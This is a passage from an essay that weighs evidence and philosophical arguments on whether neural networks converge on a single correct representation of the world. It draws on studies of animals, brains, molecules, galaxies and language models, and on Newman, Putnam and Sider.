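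### Other species and other people

Bosch and colleagues support the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis largely with evidence from living things. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, whereas people have three for colour. Bats and dolphins find objects by echo, migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that help it steer by the stars. Species differ even when they evolved in overlapping environments. According to one study they cite, the way activity is connected across the brain also reflects how closely species are related, which one would not expect if the differences were noise.

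Realists can say that in these examples, as with the ultraviolet patterns that bees see, different senses record different parts of one world. Most of the examples also concern sense organs and abilities. We can't learn how a shrimp's brain organizes what its receptors detect by counting the receptors, and two animals with very different eyes could still agree about which objects are alike.

Realism is harder to defend when two systems receive the same information and still organise it differently. Differences between people come closer to this. Bosch and colleagues mention the photograph of a dress that became famous in 2015 because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. Everyone had the same picture, and people's answers were fairly stable, so the difference was systematic. But the dress was blue and black, so a realist would say that one group was right about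 its colour and the other was wrong. Similarly, if people from one culture are more prone than others to see two equal lines as unequal, the difference is systematic, but the lines are still equal.

Other differences between people look more like specialisation. Learning to read creates a brain region that responds to written words, and extensive childhood experience with Pokémon can do the same for Pokémon characters. People also represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones. Someone who never learned to read isn't mistaken about the world, but readers have more information about letters, so a realist can treat this as a difference in what people have learned. Such differences would trouble a realist only if two groups with the same experience and equal skill developed different representations because they used the skill for different things.

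The single-task networks in Park's experiment come closer to that than any of the evidence from animals. They learned the same map equally well but arranged it differently. A linear function could still recover the same coordinates from all of them, so a realist can say that they had stored one truth in several formats. But a realist who says this can no longer treat a shared arrangement of vectors as the mark of a correct model.

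### What networks share with brains

Other studies have found representations that many networks share with human brains. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner attribute them to "general-purpose dimensions" that depend little on a network's architecture or task. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agreement among networks predicts how well they match brain responses. If networks share the dimensions that brains use and differ in the rest, that favours the realist reading.

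Hosseini and colleagues studied which pictures different networks represent similarly. They took four large vision transformers with different training and rotated their vectors for the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures until the four sets matched as closely as possible. For each picture, they averaged the four vectors and measured how much the networks differed by the distance of each vector from that average. They also compared the vision models with 12 language models that were given only the captions. The similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high for pictures that the vision models represented similarly as for pictures that they represented differently.

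The language models had no access to the pictures, so the vision models' agreement must be related to something that the captions also convey. This could be clear structure in the scene, as a realist would suppose, or it could equally be a familiar subject that people describe in a standard way. Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work to find out what the high-agreement pictures have in common. Comparing them with pictures that are visually simple but rarely described, such as close-ups of bark or gravel, could help separate the two explanations.

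Bosch and colleagues doubt that the brain studies show as much as they seem to. Researchers often compare a network with a brain by fitting a mapping with many adjustable parameters from the network's activations to the brain's responses. A mapping this flexible can make quite different networks look equally brain-like. Averaging over large parts of the brain can do the same, since two networks might predict different parts of the responses and get the same overall score. Networks also rarely match a person's brain as well as other people's brains do, so people share something that the networks lack. Better performance does not necessarily bring networks closer to the brain.

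None of this refutes the claim of shared dimensions, and a realist can say that today's networks are incomplete. But people and networks trained on people's photographs already have much in common. Finding the same dimensions in the brains of animals that live very differently, or in networks trained on an animal's view of its surroundings, would be much stronger evidence that the dimensions are universal.

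### Molecules, materials and proteins

Using scientific data is another way to reduce human influence. People still choose the instruments and the samples, but they don't decide how strongly two atoms attract each other. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of characters, some take the positions of atoms in three dimensions, some take protein sequences or structures, and some are general language models.

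On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model. Models that read strings resembled models that use atomic positions more closely than vision models had resembled language models in the 2024 study. This is partly because the molecules were small and near their most stable shape, so the string contained most of the relevant information. Protein models that read sequences agreed with those that use structures nearly twice as closely as the best such pair for small molecules.

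The weaker models differed from one another, much as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts. But on larger molecules unlike the training data of most of the materials models, nearly all the models did badly in much the same way, because their representations had lost information needed to describe these molecules. So models can agree strongly even when they all lack the necessary information.

On the familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture but different data. This complicates the main result, because the best model, UMA Medium, was trained on OMat24, the collection that supplied the test materials. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend to be both more accurate on those materials and more like UMA for that reason alone. Edamadaka and colleagues also found the trend within single families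 of models, which makes it less likely that shared data fully explains it.

The energies in these collections are also calculated rather than measured, using density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. Models trained on them could agree because atoms really behave as calculated or because the calculations share an error. Proteins with a common ancestor have similar sequences and structures, so some of the agreement among protein models might come just from recognising the same families.

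### Galaxies

Astronomers can observe one galaxy with several instruments and check a network's vectors against physical quantities they already know. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with eleven families of models and 45,000 galaxies. It tested whether a linear function of each model's vectors could predict a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models generally did better on both ground-based optical images and infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

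Within families of models, the nearest-neighbour similarity score also rose with success at predicting the physical quantities, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in each of three surveys. CKA showed no clear trend. This matches what Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and captions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier correction for chance can remove a trend in CKA, because it adjusts the best score over many pairs of layers. Borrell and colleagues used one layer per model, so this objection does not apply to their result.

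Most of these models were trained on everyday photographs that included few galaxies, if any. No human arranged the galaxies, but the features the models used to represent them came from human data. Two models could therefore represent galaxies similarly because both had learned to detect round shapes and spiral patterns in photographs. The most informative comparison used Specformer, a model trained only on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Image models that captured more physics matched Specformer more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar, even after the researchers controlled for model size. Neither kind of model was trained on the other's data, so the similarity between their representations probably came from the galaxies.

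The evidence that scale makes models more similar is weaker. Similarity rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48. In DINOv3, one of the largest families, it fell with size in 18 of 27 comparisons. Borrell and colleagues excluded DINOv3 from their later tests because it behaved so differently, and this makes the remaining models look more uniform than the full set. DINOv3's smaller models were trained to imitate its largest one, and the bigger they were, the more they resembled that model and the less they resembled other families. This looks like a separate cluster of the kind that pragmatists predict.

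A later study by some of the same researchers is less favourable to realism. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) examined every layer they could extract from 36 models. In all 139 comparisons between surveys, there was some layer at which the two sets of vectors placed the same galaxies near each other more than chance would predict. This agreement remained largely intact after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it did not come only from those properties. But the agreement was no stronger in larger models.

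They then tested whether the agreement was useful. For 31 models, they fitted a linear function that predicted redshift from the vectors for one survey and applied it unchanged to the vectors for another survey of the same galaxies. The average R² was 0.50 within a survey but negative for every model across surveys, with a median of −1.43, so guessing the average redshift each time would have worked better. In all eight comparisons involving other quantities, choosing the layer at which the two surveys agreed best gave worse predictions of brightness, size, colour or shape than choosing the layer using known values.

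The failure is less damaging to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than it looks. Suppose infrared images moved every galaxy's vector by the same amount in the same direction. Each galaxy would keep its neighbours, but every prediction of redshift would be wrong by the same amount, and R² could easily be negative. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict because it allows no adjustment between surveys. Huh and colleagues compare networks by their kernels, which ignore rotations, so they never claimed that networks would agree without such an adjustment. The galaxy test does show that a scientist who wants to use one instrument's formula on another's data needs more than agreement about neighbours.

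Another result suggests that the models have not converged on everything that matters. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the vectors of 22 models from eight families. The combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' physical properties and shapes, and it improved as the architectures became more diverse. Different models may therefore hold different information about the same galaxies. But combining them could also help if they all held the same information with different errors, because the errors would partly cancel out. Smith and Sourav started from this second explanation, which is closer to realism.

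### Sampling more widely

Bosch and colleagues think researchers have compared too narrow a range of systems to tell whether agreement is universal or limited to a cluster centred on humans. Most vision studies use convolutional networks or transformers, a few sets of still photographs, and either object recognition or a few other training objectives. The brain data are narrow too. In one widely used set of brain scans, people fix their eyes on the centre of each picture, although they normally look around and act on what they see.

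Bosch and colleagues propose adding networks whose signals loop back to earlier stages, networks with limits on energy or wiring, and networks that control a body. The training data could include smells, echoes and the surroundings of other species, and the tasks could include memory and interaction with moving scenes. Researchers would then look for clusters of systems with similar representations and ask which constraints the members of each cluster share. They might find, for example, that some networks cluster with mice and others with people, and measure how far the two clusters overlap. Bosch and colleagues also recommend choosing test images on which systems are likely to disagree, because ordinary photographs can hide differences.

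Such a survey could show that agreement is less general than Huh and colleagues suppose, but it would not by itself show that purposes cause the differences. A network trained on echoes uses its input for different tasks, but it also lacks information about colour. Park's cities offer a way to separate these two explanations. Researchers could give every network examples that reveal each city's location and altitude, then reward one group mainly for questions about location and another mainly for questions about altitude. If the two groups' representations remained different as the networks grew, missing information could not be the reason.

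## Does shared structure make a representation correct?

Even if such experiments showed that capable networks share a structure with each other and with the world, the convergence argument would still need its third premise, Sufficiency, that sharing this structure is enough to represent the world correctly. The obvious defense is the structural realism of Poincaré and Worrall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes it as the view that scientific theories give us knowledge of the form or structure of the unobservable world but not of its nature. A kernel also captures only relations, so if physics captures nothing more, a network that gets the relations right might be as correct as our best theories.

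### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended a strict version of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He held that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of whatever causes them. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect, but not which one. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

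Two collections have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group of people, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

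Now suppose each of four people knows exactly two of the others, so that their map is a ring. Someone picks up four stones and says that some relation connects them in a ring too. This must be true, because we can list the pairs (first and second, second and third, third and fourth, fourth and first), and in Russell's logic any such list counts as a relation. So we learn only how many stones there are. Newman's objection is that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

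The same problem arises for a kernel. If a kernel is correct whenever some relation in the world shares its pattern, every possible kernel is correct, including an untrained network's. Most people would say that a network that places dogs near wolves is closer to the truth than one that places dogs near jellyfish, but both kernels match some relation among the animals, if only the list of pairs that each network places close together. Knowing which animal each row of the table stands for doesn't solve the problem. Demopoulos and Friedman point out in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that Newman's problem arises even after we have settled which objects we are talking about.

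Newman's objection still applies if we require a real relation instead of an arbitrary list. He imagines four events, which he names *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, where *a* is connected to each of the others and they are not connected to one another. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this structure, and it is real but trivial. To exclude it, we would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and we cannot do that if all we know about a relation is its pattern.

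Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his statements had been "either false or trivial". He added that he had never really meant them, because he had always assumed that we also know what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time. Newman proposed much the same remedy, that we can know the structure of the unperceived world with respect to one relation we already understand, which he called causal proximity.

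Huh and colleagues' derivation uses a similar remedy by specifying the relation that the kernel should match, namely how much more often than chance two events happen close together. In the world of three colours, anyone could check by counting whether the kernel matches this relation, and it might not. Newman's objection therefore does not refute the idealised theory. It has more force against conclusions drawn from similarity scores alone, because a score of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model does not show which relation among the things in the pictures both have learned.

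### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam's case against metaphysical realism rests on a similar argument, set out in *Models and Reality* (1980). The argument starts with a consistent theory whose observable predictions are all true. Because the theory is consistent, the whole of it is true of some collection of mathematical objects. We can choose a collection with as many members as the world has, and pair each member with one thing in the world. If each of the theory's terms for unobservable things then refers to what the pairing assigns to it, the theory is true of the world, no matter what the world is like.

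A realist who thinks that such a theory could still be false has to explain why this is the wrong way to assign references. Realists usually say that "electron" refers to electrons because electrons produced the effects that led physicists to introduce the word. Putnam replied that this causal theory of reference is just more theory, and one can reinterpret its terms in the same way. Realists can answer that the causal connections themselves fix what words refer to, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. I think this answer describes the causal theory correctly, but it assumes that the world already singles out causation as the relation that fixes reference.

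Demopoulos and Friedman show that Putnam's argument closely parallels Newman's, though they could not find a clear statement of what Putnam's argument proves about realism in general. They conclude, more modestly, that if a theory's only claim is that some things have the right pattern, it is true whenever its observable predictions are true and the world contains enough things. All theories with the same observable consequences would then be equally true. For neural networks, this would settle the dispute in the pragmatists' favor, since any two networks that predicted equally well would be equally correct, however different they were inside.

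### Which relations count?

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam by dividing classes into natural and arbitrary ones, as van Fraassen (1997) explains in *Putnam's Paradox*. Electrons form a natural class, but one electron, a teapot and the Moon form an arbitrary one. On Lewis's view, words refer to natural classes where they can, which excludes most of Putnam's reinterpretations.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi similarly defend structural realism by restricting its claims to natural or causally significant properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos objects that theories can also include significant claims about relations that are not natural. He adds that we can understand a theory's content without first believing in natural relations. Other structural realists, such as James Ladyman, reject the idea that a relation is just a set of pairs, so they don't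 count a list of stones as a relation.

Researchers can choose one relation, measure it independently and test whether a network's vectors reflect it, without deciding which relations are natural in general. Park knew where the cities were, and the astronomers knew the galaxies' redshifts, so both could have found that the vectors didn't carry this information. Researchers could also test for a causal connection by moving a city in the training data and checking whether its vector moves accordingly. But these tests compare a network with the world, and a single network can pass them, so similarity to other networks is at most indirect evidence of correctness.

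### What a vector is about

A vector can reliably correlate with something in the world without being about that thing. Landau and Keren illustrate this with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. It also occurs whenever light reflected by a dog reaches the eye, so the correlation doesn't show whether the state is about the dog or the light. Now suppose a horse in poor light produces the same state. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and is mistaken. But the causes are equally consistent with the state representing "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case there was no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If every cause of a state counts as part of what it represents, the state can never be wrong, so calling it correct means nothing.

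Ruth Millikan's solution appeals to function. A smoke alarm's function is to warn of fires, so it gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off, even though toast does so as reliably as fire. In Millikan's theory, mental states get their functions from evolution. A state represents what it evolved to help the animal respond to, even if other things sometimes trigger it.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman is a problem for such theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man. Swampman would behave just as the man does, but he has no evolutionary history, so his states would seem to be about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing at first. But once Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure, his states can acquire functions and so come to represent things. Shea holds that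 functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

Landau and Keren apply these ideas to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Shea's account suggests that a trained network can have genuine representations without having evolved. But a kernel shows only how a network's responses are arranged, which does not determine what they are about or which are errors. Landau and Keren recommend studying which later parts of a network use a representation and what it helps them do. They also question whether it makes sense to ask what a representation is about apart from any task.

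They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance illustrates Fodor's disjunction problem in practice. This seems to conflate two problems. The correction removes accidental similarity, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if a vector's correlation with dogs were perfect and not accidental.

### How purposes come back in

If training gives a network's representations their functions, those functions depend on what training rewards. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, so perhaps the only function of its vector for "dog" is to carry information about which words tend to follow. A realist can reply that what people write about dogs depends partly on what dogs are like, so the vector helps predict text by tracking facts about dogs. This reply is plausible for the number of legs a dog has, but less so for the proverbs and insults that also affect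 which words follow "dog".

Words might instead refer to things because of the community that uses them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because our community has a history of using his name, and language models trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam required more, including an intention to refer to the same thing as other speakers. It also suggests that an inherited link may not be enough without functions that involve the world.

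*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a different approach by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Few people who have the concept of a quark or a prime number have perceived one. But if meaning consisted only of these relations, Newman's objection would apply again, since any large enough collection of things could stand in relations with the same pattern.

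A realist who appeals to function therefore brings purposes back into the account. A smoke alarm is about fire because people wanted to know about fires. Realists can accept this and still hold that the world is independent of people's purposes, because those purposes determine what the alarm is supposed to detect but not whether the house is burning.

The concession is more damaging to Sufficiency. Suppose two networks assign identical vectors to photographs of mushrooms, but one network's function is to identify species and the other's is to detect poison. Given a picture of a harmless strain of a poisonous species, both place it among the poisonous mushrooms. The first network has represented it correctly and the second has not, although their kernels are the same.

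### Errors that networks share

Networks with the same function can also be wrong together. Suppose an atlas places a town 100 kilometres too far east, and two networks learn the town's position from distances calculated with that atlas. Network *i*'s estimate of the east–west position is then

$$\hat x_i=x+b+e_i$$

where *x* is the true position, *b* is the atlas's error and $e_i$ is the network's own error. The difference between the two estimates is $e_1-e_2$, so the shared error cancels out. If the networks' own errors are independent and typically about 50 kilometres, the estimates will typically differ by 71 kilometres and miss the truth by 112. With better training that cuts the networks' own errors to 5 kilometres, the estimates will differ by only 7 kilometres but still miss the truth by 100. The networks have converged almost completely, and nearly all the remaining error is one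 they share.

More examples from the same atlas would not help. Examples from other sources might, since a capable network could detect that the distances conflict and learn which source is more reliable. But this works only if the other sources don't repeat the mistake, and people often copy one another's errors. Perrin's methods were unlikely to share an error this way.

### Similarity on right and wrong answers

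If similarity were a good sign of correctness, we would expect language models to resemble one another most on the questions they get right. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 800 questions on science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. They counted a question as hard if at most 4 of 14 models answered it correctly and easy if at least 10 did.

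| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.897 |
| Easy questions | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics questions | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics questions | 0.89 |
| Questions both models in a pair got wrong | 0.959 |
| Questions both models in a pair got right | 0.897 |
| Trained models, all questions | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all questions | 0.864 |

Overall, the models were more alike on hard questions than on easy ones. Their similarity was higher on hard questions by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics, they were more alike on easy questions. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They note that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and that it still needs testing. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed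 about the same overall difference as the smaller ones.

The absolute CKA scores mean little, because chance alone raises CKA for wide networks. With about 200 questions per group and vectors of a few thousand entries, even random vectors would score around 0.9. But the hard and easy groups were nearly the same size, so chance does not easily explain the difference between their scores. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher for hard questions (0.645 against 0.584).

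These results do not show that the models shared the same false beliefs. Pairs of models were more alike on questions where they gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same one (0.906). Usama and Chang think that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of a hard question, which makes their vectors less distinctive. Attention was more spread out on harder questions in six models, but this correlation does not establish the cause. A wrong answer also does not show that the representation was wrong, since a model may represent a question accurately and then reason badly about it.

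The untrained models give a clearer reason not to infer correctness from similarity. They had learned nothing about the world, yet they resembled one another more than the trained models did, both on the nearest-neighbour score (0.592 against 0.435) and on CKA. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' similar architectures. Realists can reply that Sufficiency concerns networks that share the world's structure, not networks that merely share some structure with each other. That is fair, but a similarity score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

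Usama and Chang also looked for shared information that the models did not use, which is relevant to Landau and Keren's advice to study function. They trained a simple classifier on one model's vectors to predict whether that model would answer correctly. The classifier also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information the classifier relied on from the vectors, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in another. So models can share information that has little effect on their answers, although the method could have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

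### The same picture from two different networks

Networks can also behave identically without sharing much internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. One of them draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. The researchers conventionally trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures were effectively identical.

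Because the only input is a position, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

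The trained network might contain the same features in a rotated form, which would not show up in single neurons. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely. They looked at the directions in which the activity varied most, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. Still, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways.

This result suggests that networks can be right about every input without sharing an internal organisation, so it concerns the reverse of Sufficiency. A realist might say that the bred network is the better model because only it really represents the symmetry. A pragmatist would ask what difference that makes if the pictures are the same.

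A network's internal organisation can affect how well it keeps what it knows when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built networks by hand in which one weight controls the slope of both sides, and trained ordinary networks to produce the same V. They then repeatedly trained each network to change the slope and restore it, using only examples from the right-hand side. The hand-built networks preserved the left-hand side much better than the ordinary ones. Bred networks that draw pictures showed a similar advantage. The advantage depended on the new task, because examples that broke the symmetry, or a new slope too far from the old one, could ruin the organisation.

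It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large models. A network that draws one skull encodes very little, and people's choices on Picbreeder may have favoured networks that vary in ways people find meaningful. Kumar and colleagues report a possible sign of the same problem in GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. The researchers acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer in larger models, though the fractured organisation could remain. If it does, conventional training might make networks alike partly by giving them the same defects.

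Good organisation also doesn't always determine a single solution. Lehman and Stanley note that the V between −1 and 1 is also part of a repeating triangular wave. A network organised around the wave would fit the same examples equally well, but the natural way to vary it might be to change the wave's frequency instead of the slope.

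## Can several different world models all be correct?

The V and the triangular wave agree between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 2 the V gives 2 and the wave gives 0, so they cannot both be right about the whole line. Most differences between models are milder than this conflict, but uniqueness, the last premise of the convergence argument, implies that whenever two models have different structures, at least one is wrong.

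### Four ways for models to differ

Some models differ only in notation. A temperature of 25°C is 77°F, and the formula *F* = 1.8*C* + 32 converts any Celsius reading into Fahrenheit without loss. But some statements hold on only one scale. In Celsius, 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" reflects the choice of scale rather than the weather.

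Models can also differ in their level of detail. A physicist can describe a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule, or by its temperature and pressure. The physicist could calculate the temperature from the velocities but couldn't work backwards, because countless combinations of velocities give the same temperature.

A road map and a geological map of the same county show different features. Neither contains the information needed to draw the other, but a printer could put both on one sheet without conflict. Two road maps from the same year, however, contradict each other if one shows a bridge where the other shows open water.

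We have to choose between two models only if they contradict each other. If a gas can be described correctly by its temperature and pressure, and also by the motions of its molecules, then Uniqueness is false as stated. A realist can still make the weaker claim that correct models never contradict one another and would all fit into one complete description. Incomplete models could differ even if this claim were true. Putnam rejected even the weaker claim.

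### Three objects or seven

*Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan, 2016) examines in detail Putnam's favourite example, a tiny world of three individuals. Most people would say it contains three objects. But some Polish logicians accept mereology, a theory of parts and wholes on which any two things make up a further object, their sum. They would count seven objects: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1+x_3$, $x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+x_2+x_3$. Putnam held that there is no fact about which count is right until we settle how to use the word "object", a view he called conceptual relativity.

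The obvious realist answer is that the world is like one lump of dough that can be cut in several ways. *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen, 2001) reports that Putnam replied by asking what the parts of the dough are. If the realist lists all seven pieces, they have given the Polish logician's description rather than a neutral one.

A better answer is that the two descriptions differ only in notation. If one speaker counts *n* objects, the logician counts 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose $x_1$ is red and $x_2$ is black. The logician says there is an object that is partly red and partly black, and the other speaker says there is a red object and a different, black one. Both statements describe the same situation, and the two ways of talking lead to the same predictions. Our choice of description doesn't determine what exists. Marvan concludes that conceptual relativity is compatible with realism, which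 Putnam himself accepted late in life.

But being able to convert one description into another doesn't guarantee that they describe the same thing. Putnam pointed out that formal systems of genetics and number theory might be convertible into each other. Marvan thinks we can simply see that both descriptions of the three individuals concern one world, but he finds this harder to justify in Putnam's later example from physics. In certain numbers of dimensions, physicists can rewrite a theory of fermions, which cannot share a quantum state, as an equivalent theory of bosons, which can. Putnam concluded that the two kinds of particle are artefacts of the representation. If he was right, two networks could model such a system in very different terms and both be correct.

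Other philosophers think the two counts do contradict each other. Raatikainen objects that one can adopt the logician's vocabulary and still deny that sums exist, so accepting sums requires a further postulate as well as a choice of language. Peter van Inwagen thinks we can't make it true that a cat and a dog have a sum by deciding that they do, just as we can't make a golden mountain exist by deciding that there is one. Even if these philosophers are right, predictions are the same whichever count is correct, so training on observations could not push a network towards the correct one.

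### The world's own joints

A realist can also reply that both descriptions may be true but are not equally good. Sider argues in *Writing the Book of the World* that a fully successful representation must also use the right concepts, those that match the world's own divisions, or "joints".

The standard example of a wrong concept is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. In *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* (2013), Sider says that a description in such words could be true, and in a sense equivalent to the physicist's, but still defective. He also thinks there may be a privileged sense of "there is". If so, it is a substantive question how many objects Putnam's small world contains in that sense.

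Sider recommends finding the joints by choosing concepts and theory together, as the pair that gives the simplest and most powerful laws. Mass and charge do well on this test, while the signs of the zodiac do badly. The philosopher Cian Dorr objected that one could define "mass\*" as the seventeenth root of mass and substitute it for "mass" throughout physics. The new theory would look exactly as simple as the old one, but it would be false. A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, but only about 1.56 times the mass\*. Correcting the theory would make it more complicated, since force would equal acceleration times the seventeenth power of mass\*.

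Uniqueness is most plausible on Sider's view, which could single out one of several true and equivalent descriptions. But the usual similarity scores would not show whether a network had learned that description. Suppose one network uses separate directions in its vector space for mass and charge, and another uses two directions that each combine mass and charge. If the second network's vectors are a rotation of the first's, their kernels are identical, even though only the first network separates mass from charge, which are distinct quantities in physics.

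It is also unclear how far joints extend beyond physics. Sider gives the example of Europe, where the choice of region reflects human history even if the word only names a part of the planet and the facts about that part don't depend on anyone's mind. Many of the categories that networks learn from people may be like this. A network can correctly identify photographs of furniture even though furniture is a category only because of how people live. A realist can answer that some everyday categories still match the joints better than others, as "green" does better than "grue".

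### Contradictions that no evidence can settle

If two models contradict each other, we normally look for evidence against one of them. This doesn't work when a theory is underdetermined, meaning that a rival that contradicts it fits the evidence equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from Newton's physics. The laws of motion predict the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. There is one rival for each velocity, and no experiment can distinguish between these infinitely many theories.

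When two scientific theories fit the evidence equally well, later evidence usually favors one of them. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) describes two explanations for the part of Mercury's orbital shift that Newton's theory left over, an unseen planet called Vulcan and Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers never found Vulcan, and in 1919 they observed that the Sun shifted the apparent positions of stars by the angle Einstein had predicted.

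Most philosophers of science think that permanent ties between rival theories are rare. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that new instruments keep changing what we can observe, so theories that now predict the same observations may later differ. Philosophers have also proposed methods for constructing a rival to any theory that fits the same evidence. Kyle Stanford replies that some of these methods only revive general scepticism, for instance by supposing that powerful beings manipulate our experience. Others add a claim that doesn't affect the theory's predictions, such as a claim about the velocity of the universe. If we drop that claim, the rivals become one theory.

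To prove that two theories make all the same predictions, one usually has to show how to convert one into the other, which suggests they differ only in notation. But John Earman has found cases that are harder to explain this way. Einstein's theory of gravity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. Only one shape would be right, and no learner inside the universe could find out which.

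Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence. Tulodziecki describes a long dispute over whether simplicity is evidence of truth or only a practical advantage. She thinks neither side can settle the dispute with a general argument, and that serious rival theories in real science usually all have virtues like simplicity.

A shared preference for simplicity could therefore make networks converge on a model even if it isn't true. If many networks learned how the planets move relative to one another, they would probably all leave out the velocity of the universe or treat it as zero. We could not learn from their agreement whether the universe is at rest.

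Temporary ties matter more for today's networks. Two networks can fit their training data equally well but make conflicting predictions about new inputs, as the V and the wave do. More data can settle such a conflict. But Stanford argues that in the history of science, the evidence has repeatedly supported theories nobody had yet thought of. Networks with similar designs may likewise have missed a whole family of models that fit the data just as well.

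### Real patterns

Several philosophers have argued that the world exists independently of us but can be correctly modelled in more than one way. Their views suggest different expectations about convergence among neural networks, although they were not writing about that subject.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can describe the picture by stating the rule for the bars and naming the exceptions, at about ten bits each. Even if the rule took 50 bits, the total would be about 140. As more dots are changed at random, the saving shrinks and finally disappears.

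Dennett argues that giving a picture a short name, such as "F", does not make it easy to describe. A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and such names would be as long as the lists they replaced.

A shorter description can exist even if no one has found it. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we miss, and that those patterns were there all along. The same data can also contain several patterns. Ice cream sales may follow both a weekly and a seasonal cycle, and a model that captures only one of them still captures a real pattern.

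*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* applies Dennett's idea to learning and argues that people build internal models of their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they sense. If networks do the same, we should expect them to agree on the patterns that most shorten the description of their data and to differ on those that shorten it only a little, especially when their capacity is limited. This fits the finding that vision and language models agree more on broad categories than on details. But how much a pattern shortens the description depends on the data, so networks with different data could rank the same real patterns differently.

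### Perspectives and practices

In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere compared scientific theories to colour vision. Most people have three types of colour receptor and some have two, so a ripe tomato and its leaves may look very different to one person and similar to another. Giere thought that neither person sees the colours incorrectly, and that instruments and theories also show us the world only from a perspective.

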